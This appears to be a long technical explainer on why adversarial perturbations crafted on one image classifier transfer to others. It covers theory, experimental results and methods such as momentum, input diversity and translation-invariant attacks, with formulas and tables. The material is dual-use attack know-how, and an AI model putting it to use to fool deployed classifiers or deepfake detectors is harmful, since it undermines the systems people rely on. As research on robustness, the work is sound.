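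The example shows how overfitting can happen, but it isn't evidence that real networks behave this way, because the losses were chosen to produce the effect. The result also depends on the shape of the budget. If $a$ and $b$ were two separate pixels, each with its own cap of 1, the attack would push both to 1, and the unseen model's loss would end at its maximum. Under the per-pixel caps that most attacks use, transfer therefore falls only where the shared feature and the quirk need opposite changes to the same pixels, one brighter and the other darker. Otherwise, transfer would stall rather than fall. Features in real images are spread over many pixels, so some conflict is likely, but how much has to be measured.

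### A formal version and its limits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into a theorem. Their attacker has $N$ surrogates and maximises the average loss over them, $J_E$. The case of one surrogate is $N = 1$. Let $\delta^*$ be the perturbation within the budget that has the highest average loss over all models in $P$. The *transferability error* of any other perturbation $\delta$ is how far it falls short of that:

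$$TE(\delta) = J_P(\delta^*) - J_P(\delta).$$

The error is never negative, and it is zero for a perturbation that transfers as well as any perturbation can. In the two-direction example, if every model in use had the loss $t$, the error would be 0.02 for the single step and 0.69 for the perturbation that maximizes $s$.

The attacker cannot measure this error, but Yao and colleagues show that it is small if the surrogates are representative. Because $\delta$ maximises the loss on the surrogates, $J_E(\delta)$ is at least as large as $J_E(\delta^*)$. Adding the difference between them to the error can only make it larger, so

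$$TE(\delta) \;\le\; [\,J_P(\delta^*) - J_E(\delta^*)\,] + [\,J_E(\delta) - J_P(\delta)\,] \;\le\; 2\,\sup\,|J_P - J_E|,$$

where the last term is twice the largest gap between the two averages on any input.

The next task is to bound that gap. Yao and colleagues took the standard proof for the generalisation of trained models and swapped the roles of models and data. With one free constant in their theorem set to 2, the result is that, with probability at least $1 - q$,

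$$TE \;\le\; 4R_N + \beta\sqrt{\frac{36}{N}\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2H}}{q}}.$$

The bound depends on four quantities:

- $N$ is the number of surrogates. More of them make the bound smaller.
- $R_N$ measures how freely an input can be tailored to some surrogates and not others. To compute it, one gives each surrogate a random plus or minus sign and looks for an input with high loss on the plus models and low loss on the minus models. For simple fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that an upper limit on $R_N$ shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$ and with the size of the weights.
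- $H$ measures how much the surrogates depend on one another. It equals 1 if they are independent and is larger otherwise.
- $\beta$ is the largest value the loss can take.

Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should use more surrogates, make them more diverse and, where overfitting is a problem, make them simpler. Ensemble experiments by other researchers support the first two recommendations. But the theorem supports all three only weakly, because its bounds are so large. No transferability error can exceed $\beta$, since every loss lies between 0 and $\beta$. With one surrogate and $q = 0.05$, the square-root term alone is about $13\beta$, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the single-surrogate attacks that first prompted talk of overfitting. With 18 surrogates, the most that Yao and colleagues combined in one attack, the term is still about $3\beta$. Even if the surrogates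 were independent and $R_N$ were zero, it would take 171 of them to bring the bound below $\beta$.

Yao and colleagues point out that independence is also unrealistic. Image classifiers trained on similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong. Their theorem allows for this through $H$, but in their simplified case, where a constant share of the models is fixed instead of drawn at random, the bound on the second term no longer goes to zero however many surrogates the attacker adds.

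The theorem also makes other assumptions that real attacks may not meet. The loss must have a maximum, but cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. The surrogates and the unseen model must also come from the same distribution. Yao and colleagues argue that this can be the distribution of all models that perform well on the task. That definition is reasonable, but an attacker can't use it to determine whether the available surrogates are typical of the distribution. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which attacks large models that take both images and text, derives a different guarantee with the same difficulty. Its bound applies to an unseen model only if some reweighting of the conditions tried on the surrogates closely approximates that model's response to every perturbation being compared. Similar internal representations are not enough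 to establish this.

The theorem's most important limitation for explaining overfitting is that it leaves out the number of steps. It assumes the attack has found the exact maximum on the surrogates and compares that maximum with the best possible perturbation. In the two-direction example, the gap between $s$ and $t$ is at most 1.7, so the simpler inequality above caps the error at 3.4 for both the single step and the maximum of $s$. The actual error is 0.02 for the single step and 0.69 for the maximum of $s$, and because the bound is the same for both, it cannot explain why the single step transfers better.

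A second theorem by Yao and colleagues suggests how the number of attack steps could matter. It bounds the expected difference between the loss on the surrogates and the loss over all models, using the *mutual information* between the surrogates' parameters and the adversarial example, which measures how much one could learn about the parameters by studying the example. This is perhaps the closest formal counterpart to the everyday idea of overfitting. If later steps write more of the surrogate's details into the perturbation, the mutual information rises and the guarantee weakens. With one surrogate, though, the bound is useful only if the mutual information is below about three bits, and Yao and colleagues did not measure how mutual information changes during an attack.

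Yao and colleagues tracked transfer itself. They trained 54 small networks on each of three collections of small images, used them as surrogates in a 20-step attack with momentum (which carries over gradients from earlier steps), and tested the results on a separately trained ResNet-18. They describe the later steps as a potential "overfitting" phase, but success and loss both rose steadily throughout. Attacking several surrogates at once and using momentum are both supposed to prevent overfitting, so the steady rise is compatible with these methods having prevented it. The same rise would also be expected if there had been no overfitting to prevent. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the experiment with one surrogate and no momentum.

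## Other explanations for poor transfer

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) attacked a single ResNet-50 using I-FGSM without momentum and measured success on other networks as the number of steps grew. Transfer rose and then levelled off, whereas overfitting should eventually have made it fall. This leaves room for other explanations of poor transfer: the attack may stop too early, the perturbation may be too small, the models may differ too much, or the perturbation may rely on features that only some models use.

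### Attacks that stop too early

Zhang, Benz and colleagues suggest that researchers usually choose steps that add up to exactly the budget partly because they fear overfitting. They instead fixed the step size and ran the attack for longer, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a budget of 16 levels. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. They attributed its usual poor transfer to "its small T rather than its large T", where $T$ is the number of steps.

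Because success on the surrogate soon reaches its maximum, the team also recorded how far the correct label dropped in each model's ranking of the 1,000 labels. As the number of steps increased, the label dropped on both the surrogate and the unseen models, so the perturbation was not overfitting to the surrogate. On the unseen models, the label fell to about 15th place on average after 20 steps of one level each, and to about 40th with larger steps.

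Part of this rise occurs because the early steps also make the perturbation larger. An attack that moves one level at a time needs at least 16 steps to use a budget of 16. Other experiments found that transfer declined with more steps. In *LGV*, transfer from a single network peaked at around 50 steps, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet classifiers, found that I-FGSM usually transferred better with fewer steps. Transfer may rise until the perturbation reaches its budget and fall only much later, but the 2018 result doesn't fit that pattern easily.

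The case for longer attacks is stronger when the attack is targeted. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) noticed in *On Success and Simplicity* that earlier work had usually stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer, as if they were untargeted. They ran theirs on 1,000 images for 300 steps, with a step size of 2 levels and a total budget of 16. All the attacks in their main comparison used momentum, smoothed the gradient, and randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient.

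They also changed the loss. A classifier's last layer gives each label a score, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Their preferred attack raises the target label's logit instead of minimizing the cross-entropy loss for that label. The table gives the share of images that the unseen model assigned to the target label.

| Surrogate → unseen model | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
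|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | cross-entropy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
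| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | logit | 3.6% | 11.7% | 13.2% |

With the logit loss, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 more than doubled between 20 and 300 steps, while with cross-entropy it had nearly stopped improving by step 100. Transfer fell steadily in only one case in the table, from VGG-16 with cross-entropy, where it dropped from 0.5% of images to 0.1%.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference between the losses with a short calculation. Write $z_j$ for the logit of label $j$ and $p_t$ for the probability of the target label $t$. The two losses and their slopes are

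$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1,$$

$$L_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1.$$

When the surrogate assigns the target class a probability of 0.5, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit is −0.5. At a probability of 0.99 the slope is −0.01, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. The slope of the logit loss is always −1.

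Shrinkage alone can't be the whole reason, because I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. A gradient a hundred times smaller produces exactly the same step unless the computer rounds it to zero. The direction of the gradient matters too. *S4ST* (2024) writes out the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the features that enter the last layer:

$$(p_t - 1)\,w_t + \sum_{i \ne t} p_i w_i \;=\; \sum_{i \ne t} p_i\,(w_i - w_t),$$

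where $w_i$ holds the weights that turn those features into the logit of label $i$. The right-hand form follows because the probabilities sum to 1. The cross-entropy attack thus works on the target's lead over whichever labels still have some probability, while the logit attack raises the target's own score regardless of the others. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), measurements on 50 adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fit this picture. Under cross-entropy, the logits of the target and of other labels all rose quickly in the first few steps, and the target's lead then stopped growing.

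A stall in transfer counts as overfitting only if the attack is still improving on the surrogate. When Zhao and colleagues followed 100 of their images, the cross-entropy loss on the surrogate quickly approached zero, so there was almost nothing left to gain. The logit attack kept raising the target class's score on the surrogate, and transfer rose too.

The choice of loss mattered most for difficult targets. When the target was the label the model ranked second on the clean image, cross-entropy succeeded slightly more often than the logit loss (89.9% against 83.8%). For the lowest-ranked label, the logit loss succeeded twice as often as cross-entropy (52.8% against 25.1%).

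Stopping early can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Zhao and colleagues used several surrogates at once to test the loss that Li had designed to counter shrinking gradients. It led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps, but trailed by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. Computing time is a poor reason to stop so soon, since 300 steps took about three seconds per image. Suya and colleagues argue for giving attacks equal time instead of equal numbers of steps, and found that this let some attacks take more steps and succeed more often.

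The overfitting account can still explain the long targeted runs, which may have improved transfer because the attack already included a remedy. When Zhao and colleagues tested their three modifications separately, random resizing improved targeted transfer substantially, while momentum and smoothing each barely improved it. They attribute this to resizing stopping the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate. The long runs refute the general claim that more steps hurt transfer, but they don't establish that plain I-FGSM would avoid overfitting over 300 steps.

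### Perturbations that are too small

The previous sections noted that an iterative attack can end with a smaller perturbation than FGSM under the same cap. The effect is easy to calculate. If each of $T$ steps moves a pixel by $\epsilon/T$, the final perturbation is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. This is an average of $T$ full-budget FGSM steps. *Looking From the Future* (2024) points out that such an average is smaller overall than the steps themselves unless they are all identical, which can happen only if the loss is strictly linear.

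Suppose an iterative attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels each. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 levels from its original value, rather than the 16 it would reach if every step went the same way. If each step at every pixel independently has a 70% chance of going in that pixel's usual direction, the average squared change is $6.4^2 + 10 \times 1.6^2 \times 0.84 \approx 62.5$. The root-mean-square change is then about 7.9 levels, compared with 16 for FGSM. If both directions were equally likely at each step, it would be about 5.1.

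Real gradients may not behave like this, but a difference of that size would matter, since transfer rose so much when Kurakin and colleagues doubled the cap from 8 to 16 levels. Ten-step I-FGSM may lose much of its transfer just because it uses only about half of its perturbation budget.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps, and found that I-FGSM's transfer rate rose and fell closely with both the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) and the average absolute change per pixel. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues describe a 2020 attack using randomly resized inputs that succeeded more often when each step was as large as the whole budget of 16 levels. With steps that large, each pixel is always 16 levels above its original value, 16 below it or exactly at it, unless it is too close to the end of the valid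 range to move that far.

Size can't fully explain transfer. FGSM's perturbation is already about as large as the cap allows, so if size alone decided transfer, I-FGSM could never overtake FGSM. Yet in experiments by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, it did once it had enough steps. The extra steps must have improved the perturbation's pattern as well as increased its size. This is a problem for the size explanation, but at least as much of a problem for the view that extra steps only fit the surrogate.

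The cleanest test would compare one-step and iterative perturbations of the same overall size. The closest results are the near-ties between the two that Liu and colleagues and Petrov and Hospedales found. But Liu and colleagues' result involved perturbations well above the usual cap, and Petrov and Hospedales' involved images clipped to a common cap, which doesn't guarantee the same overall size.

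Two other papers match the perturbation sizes of single-step and iterative attacks, but they compare the attacks' *interactions* rather than their success on unseen models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) makes the single step as long as all the iterative steps combined, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) sets the two perturbations' $L_2$ norms equal. An interaction measures how much changing two pixels together adds to the effect of changing each separately. For changes $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ to pixels $a$ and $b$, it is $\delta_a H_{ab}\,\delta_b$, where $H_{ab}$ is the rate at which the loss's slope at $a$ changes as $b$ changes.

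A comparison of transfer at equal norm within the usual cap therefore seems to be missing, though it would be simple to run. For an iterative perturbation with a root-mean-square change of 8 levels, the fair comparison is an FGSM step of 8 levels on the same image, not one of 16.

### Models that differ too much

Transfer can also fail because the surrogate was a poor guide to the unseen model from the start. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines three quantities to measure this. The derivation assumes the loss is linear in the input, which is reasonable for small changes or smooth models. It also limits the overall length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, rather than the change to each pixel.

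Let $g_s$ be the input gradient on the surrogate and $g_u$ the one on the unseen model. The best perturbation for the surrogate has length $\epsilon$ and points along $g_s$, so $\delta = \epsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$. On the unseen model, it raises the loss by approximately

$$\delta \cdot g_u \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_u}{\|g_s\|_2} \;=\; \epsilon \, S \, R, \qquad S = \|g_u\|_2, \qquad R = \frac{g_s \cdot g_u}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_u\|_2}.$$

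The *input-gradient size*, $S$, measures how sensitive the unseen model is to changes in its input, and does not depend on the surrogate. The *gradient alignment*, $R$, is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the unseen model's. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. An attacker with full access to the unseen model would raise its loss by $\epsilon S$, so $R$ is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves.

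For example, suppose the surrogate's gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the budget is 0.5. Against a model with gradient $(8, 6)$, $S$ is 10 and $R$ is 0.96, so the loss rises by 4.8. Against a model with gradient $(1.6, 1.2)$, $R$ is still 0.96, but $S$ is only 2, so the loss rises by 0.96. The second model resists the attack better even though its gradient is just as well aligned with the surrogate's. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) likewise argues that, for a single model, the gradient's size determines how large a budget a one-step attack needs.

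The third quantity, the *variability of the loss*, describes the surrogate:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D[\,\ell_s^2\,] - \mathbb{E}_D[\,\ell_s\,]^2.$$

Here $\ell_s$ is the surrogate's loss at a given input, and the averages run over surrogates trained on different samples $D$ of the same kind of data. If retraining on a new sample changes the loss a lot, the attack may be climbing towards a maximum that exists only for the surrogate trained on the first sample.

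Demontis and colleagues tested the three quantities on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on another 5,900, perturbed 1,000 test images, and repeated the experiment ten times. Their models included logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex version and a simpler one with a stronger penalty on complexity (regularisation).

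The simpler targets had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under attack. The simpler surrogates had less variable losses and produced perturbations that transferred better. For every learning algorithm, the reported significance levels imply that the simpler surrogate's perturbations transferred better in all ten repetitions. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. Attacks also retained more of their white-box damage after transfer when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned.

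They repeated the experiment with Android malware. To avoid breaking the app, the attacker could only add features, up to a limit of 30. Attacks crafted on the simpler surrogates again transferred better, in at least nine of the ten repetitions for every algorithm.

$S$ and $V$ are comparable only between models that use the same learning algorithm. For example, the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model. Targets can also be fragile in ways that gradients don't show. In one random forest, a collection of decision trees, a tree chose between the digits 8 and 9 by checking whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's answer.

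Part of the pattern also appears in larger image networks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, was the best surrogate for 8 of 14 attacks. It was also the network least often fooled by transferred attacks for 8 of the 14. Larger networks such as DenseNet-201 were among the worst surrogates. This is only indirect support, because "simple" here describes the architecture rather than stronger regularisation. Slightly robust networks, which are trained to resist small perturbations, are another case where a smoother model may be a better surrogate.

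Alignment at the clean image can't explain why transfer between two models often differs by direction, because $R$ is the same in both directions. When Zhao and colleagues ran the logit attack for 300 steps, 62.7% of the perturbations made on ResNet-50 caused VGG-16 to predict the target label, but only 11.2% of those made on VGG-16 did so on ResNet-50. The gap might come from differences in the targets' sensitivity or the surrogates' quality, or from what happens later along the attack's path.

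Differences between models explain some of the benchmark results better than overfitting does. FGSM does far worse on the transformers than on the other convolutional networks, even though it takes only one step and so can't overfit through iteration. I-FGSM does only slightly worse on the transformers than FGSM. Most of the weakness against transformers is therefore present after one step. Their gradients may point in different directions, or they may be harder to fool.

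$S$ and $R$ at the starting point can't explain why transfer would fall between the first step and the tenth, because for a fixed pair of models and a fixed image they don't change however long the attack runs. Alignment could fall as the attack proceeds, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues implied when they proposed that gradients near the clean image transfer best. But that loss of alignment is close to what most people mean by overfitting. $V$ also overlaps with overfitting, since a maximum that disappears when the surrogate is retrained is peculiar to that surrogate. A related concern motivates the search for flat maxima, where the loss stays high if the image moves slightly.

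### Features that only some models use

Input gradients can disagree because the models have learned different things. The non-robust features introduced in the last section offer an account of what they share. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines them for a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $h$ that turns an image into a number, and it is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

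$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot h(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot h(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature passes only the first test. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so classifiers learn such features alongside the robust ones.

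In a stricter version of the original relabelling experiment, the team assigned wrong labels by a fixed rule rather than at random, so that, for example, every dog might be labelled "cat". The dogs' shapes are still visible in those images, so a network that learned from shape would call ordinary dogs cats. To classify ordinary images correctly, a network has to learn mainly from the perturbations.

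| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The figures are accuracies on ordinary test images. The fixed rule also helps with an objection by Gabriel Goh, who showed that the perturbations in the random version carry small traces of robust features, which can give a network a little accuracy. Under the fixed rule, the robust features already in each image pull the network towards the wrong answer, so it is harder to attribute the 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to those traces. Guessing would give 10%.

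The next experiment connected these features to transfer. The team perturbed images against a ResNet-50, relabelled them by the fixed rule, and trained five architectures on the result. An architecture that reaches high accuracy this way is evidently good at learning the features in the ResNet-50's perturbations. If transfer depends on shared features, those perturbations should also fool an ordinary classifier of that architecture more often. As predicted, adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 transferred more often to architectures that were more accurate after the relabelled training.

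This only weakly supports the shared-feature account, because the experiment covered five architectures and one surrogate. The ranking may also reflect how closely each architecture resembles ResNet-50 in general, which would improve both learning and transfer. In that case the experiment measures much the same thing as gradient alignment, which shared features probably cause.

Preetum Nakkiran challenged the broader claim in 2019 by constructing adversarial examples that didn't transfer and from which a new network couldn't learn to classify ordinary images. The team behind *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes. They also counted Nakkiran's result as support, because their account predicts that perturbations without shared features won't transfer. Both points seem right. The account explains successful transfer well,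 but a failed transfer could mean either that the perturbation used a quirk of the surrogate or that it used a real pattern in the data that the unseen model had not learned.

Targeted attacks are a harder case. Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and, with no perturbation budget, optimised 4,000 images towards randomly chosen labels on ResNet-50. When they used the logit loss, DenseNet-121 assigned the target label to 84.1% of the images and VGG-16 to 74.2%, and the images contained recognisable traces of the target objects. They concluded that targeted transfer depends on robust features that people can also recognise, while non-robust features are enough for untargeted transfer. But robust features are much easier to produce without a budget, so the conclusion may not fully apply to perturbations limited to 16 levels.

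The shared-feature account is better seen as a version of the overfitting explanation's second premise than as a rival explanation. It leaves out the third premise, that the attack relies more on the attacked detector's peculiarities as it continues. The results of Crawford and colleagues make that premise doubtful for copies of one architecture.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

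Each alternative predicts a different result from overfitting in at least one experiment. Researchers have run parts of all four.

| Alternative | Observation needed | What overfitting predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack stops too early | Loss on the surrogate and on unseen models over hundreds of plain I-FGSM steps | Transfer stalls or falls while the surrogate's loss still rises | A rise and then a plateau in one study, a peak near 50 steps in another |
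| The perturbation is too small | Transfer of one-step and iterative perturbations with equal norms, within 16 levels | The one-step perturbation still transfers better | Near-ties, but only for larger perturbations or after clipping to a common cap |
| The models differ too much | Gradient alignment between the same two models at every step | Alignment starts higher and falls as the attack proceeds | Measurements at clean images, without the later steps |
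| The models share too few features | Accuracy of new networks trained on relabelled images from early and late steps | Late perturbations teach a new network less about ordinary images | Results for finished perturbations only |

The alignment test depends heavily on which models are compared. Two networks that differ in architecture, training data and training method may disagree for any of these reasons, so it would be clearer to compare pairs that differ in only one respect, including matched pairs of deepfake detectors. The relabelling test also needs perturbations of equal size at every step. Otherwise, a new network could learn more from larger perturbations just because they are easier to detect.

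## Averaging gradients over steps, neighbours and transformed images

An attacker with only one surrogate can still change how the attack chooses its steps. Plain I-FGSM bases each step on the gradient at a single point, so the step is affected by any peculiarity of the surrogate there. The remedies in this section instead average gradients over earlier steps, nearby points or transformed copies of the image.

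A simple model indicates what averaging could achieve. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that other models share and a part peculiar to the surrogate. At a given pixel the peculiar part has variance $\sigma^2$, and the peculiar parts of any two gradients have correlation $\rho$. Averaging $N$ gradients keeps the shared part and reduces the variance of the peculiar part to

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

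With $\rho = 0.2$, averaging 5 gradients leaves 36% of the variance, 20 leave 24%, and 200 still leave just over 20%. Extra gradients soon stop helping because averaging can't remove a quirk that affects all of them. Making the gradients differ more from one another then helps more than adding to their number, provided they keep the shared part. Real gradients won't divide this neatly, but the model helps explain why some of these attacks gain much more than others from the same computation.

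### Past steps

The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients so far and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The *decay factor* $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is plain I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ every past gradient counts equally.

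The pixel from the first section started at 100, with a budget of 16 and a step of 10, and its gradients were +0.003, +0.0004 and −0.002. The table adds made-up sums for the whole image and, for simplicity, uses the same gradients whatever path the attack takes. Normalised gradients and totals are in millionths.

| Step | Gradient at the pixel | Sum over the image | Normalised gradient | Total, $\mu=1$ | Pixel, $\mu=1$ | Total, $\mu=0.5$ | Pixel, $\mu=0.5$ |
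|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.003 | 300 | +10 | +10 | 110 | +10 | 110 |
| 2 | +0.0004 | 100 | +4 | +14 | 116 | +9 | 116 |
| 3 | −0.002 | 400 | −5 | +9 | 116 | −0.5 | 106 |

With $\mu = 1$, the negative gradient in the third step is too small to cancel the first two gradients, so the pixel stays at its limit of 116. With $\mu = 0.5$, the accumulated gradient has decayed enough for the pixel to move back to 106, the same value I-FGSM gave.

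In tests on Inception v3 with $\mu$ between 0 and 2, transfer peaked at about $\mu = 1$. At that value, the perturbations fooled three other ordinary networks 44% of the time on average, compared with 20% for I-FGSM and 27% for FGSM. Transfer stayed high as the number of steps rose to ten, while I-FGSM's fell. Adversarially trained networks were still hard to fool, and the most resistant one misclassified less than 16% of the images, whichever surrogate the attack used.

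*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* offers two explanations for why momentum improves transfer. With momentum, successive updates pointed in more similar directions than I-FGSM's, which could carry the attack past small regions where only the surrogate errs, like the one Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16. Steadier directions also make the perturbation larger, which may help it transfer.

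The second explanation could account for much of the gain. In the earlier example of a pixel that goes up seven times and down three, I-FGSM used only 6.4 of the 16 levels. If the gradients are equal in size and have the signs + + + + − + − + − +, the running total at $\mu = 1$ stays positive, and the pixel moves the full 16 levels. Momentum's advantage over I-FGSM is therefore poor evidence that I-FGSM overfits. Its advantage over FGSM is more informative, since FGSM already uses nearly the whole budget. That advantage was large with Inception v3 as the surrogate, but in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50, MI-FGSM averages 33% on the twelve other models and FGSM 29%.

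A variant by Lin and colleagues uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient from optimisation. It first steps ahead by $\alpha\mu g_t$ in the direction of the running total, then computes the gradient there. This lets the attack correct a bad direction one step earlier. In the benchmark it averages 35%, a small gain that requires no extra gradient computations.

### Nearby points

Momentum only averages gradients from points that the attack actually visits. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also sampled points around the path. Their attack, VMI-FGSM, computes

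$$v_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(f(x_t + r_i), y) \;-\; \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y),$$

where each $r_i$ is random noise. At the next step it adds $v_t$ to the new gradient before updating the momentum. Wang and He call $v_t$ the "gradient variance", but it is a vector, the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the point itself. If the gradient changes little between one step and the next, the last term of $v_t$ nearly cancels the new gradient, and the attack ends up following the neighbourhood average.

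They used 20 neighbours with noise of up to 24 levels per pixel, one and a half times the budget, so a neighbour can be noisier than any image the attack may output. This doesn't matter because the attacker only uses the neighbours to compute gradients. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, average success on three other ordinary networks rose from 41% for MI-FGSM to 67%, and on three adversarially trained networks from 11% to 27%. But each step needs 21 gradients, so ten steps need 210, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

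### Transformed copies

Data augmentation trains a model on flipped, cropped or resized copies of each image so that it can't rely on details that change from copy to copy. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to attacks. Another reason was that simple image transformations were known to defeat many adversarial examples, so a perturbation that still works on transformed images has passed a harder test.

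Their diverse input method (DIM) transforms the image with probability 0.5 at each step. It enlarges the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330. The attack computes one gradient per step through the resulting image, so the averaging happens over successive steps, not within each one.

Xie and colleagues tested DIM on 5,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They used Inception v3 as the surrogate and let each pixel value change by at most 15 levels. The figures are averages over three other normally trained networks.

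| | Original image | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 12% | 28% |
| With momentum | 33% | 57% |

Resizing adds 16 points without momentum and 24 with it. The gain is probably larger with momentum because momentum combines gradients from several random sizes, whereas without it each step depends on just one. In the benchmark, which builds DIM on MI-FGSM, DIM averages 46% on the twelve other models, compared with 33% for MI-FGSM, and both use ten gradients.

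In an attack, the surrogate model plays the role of training data, so augmentation means producing more models. Lin and colleagues argued that if a transformation $T$ hardly changes the loss, then $f'(x) = f(T(x))$ is in effect another classifier that does the same task about as well. They called this *model augmentation*. Attacking several transformed copies of an image then resembles attacking several surrogates, without having to train them.

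Lin and colleagues' scale-invariant method (SIM) makes five copies of an image by multiplying every pixel value by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, then averages their gradients. To check that scaling preserves the loss, they scaled 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2 and measured the average loss of four networks, which stayed nearly constant up to a factor of 1.3. The smallest factor in the attack, 1/16, is below the range they tested. SIM averages 44% in the benchmark, slightly less than DIM, even though it uses five times as many gradients. The reason may be that five fixed copies that differ only in scale are too alike.

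All these extra "models" share the surrogate's weights. Transformations may still expose the surrogate's quirks, since the perturbations that Crawford and colleagues built to fool only one network rarely survived them. But perturbations from their ordinary attack nearly always survived, so the transformations would have had little to filter out in that experiment.

#### Shifting without extra gradients

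The translation-invariant method (TIM) averages over shifted copies of an image but computes only one gradient. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) designed it to attack defended models. They found that these models rely on different regions of an image than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation fitted to the region one surrogate uses may miss the region the defended model uses.

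Let $T_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, with a weight $w_{ij}$ for each shift. The gradient of the weighted loss is

$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,L(f(T_{ij}(x)),y) \;=\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big) \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(G(x)\big),$$

where $G(x)$ is the surrogate's input gradient at $x$. The first equality says that the attacker has to shift each copy's gradient back before adding it. The approximation assumes that a small shift barely changes the gradient, as it should if a convolutional network recognises an object wherever it appears. The right-hand side then needs only $G(x)$, and adding up weighted, shifted versions of one gradient is the same as blurring it. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the blur replaces 49 gradients, and with shifts of up to ten it replaces 441.

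Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +4, −2 and +4. An equal-weight blur gives the middle pixel their average, +2, so its sign changes from minus to plus and all three pixels brighten. This makes the perturbation smoother.

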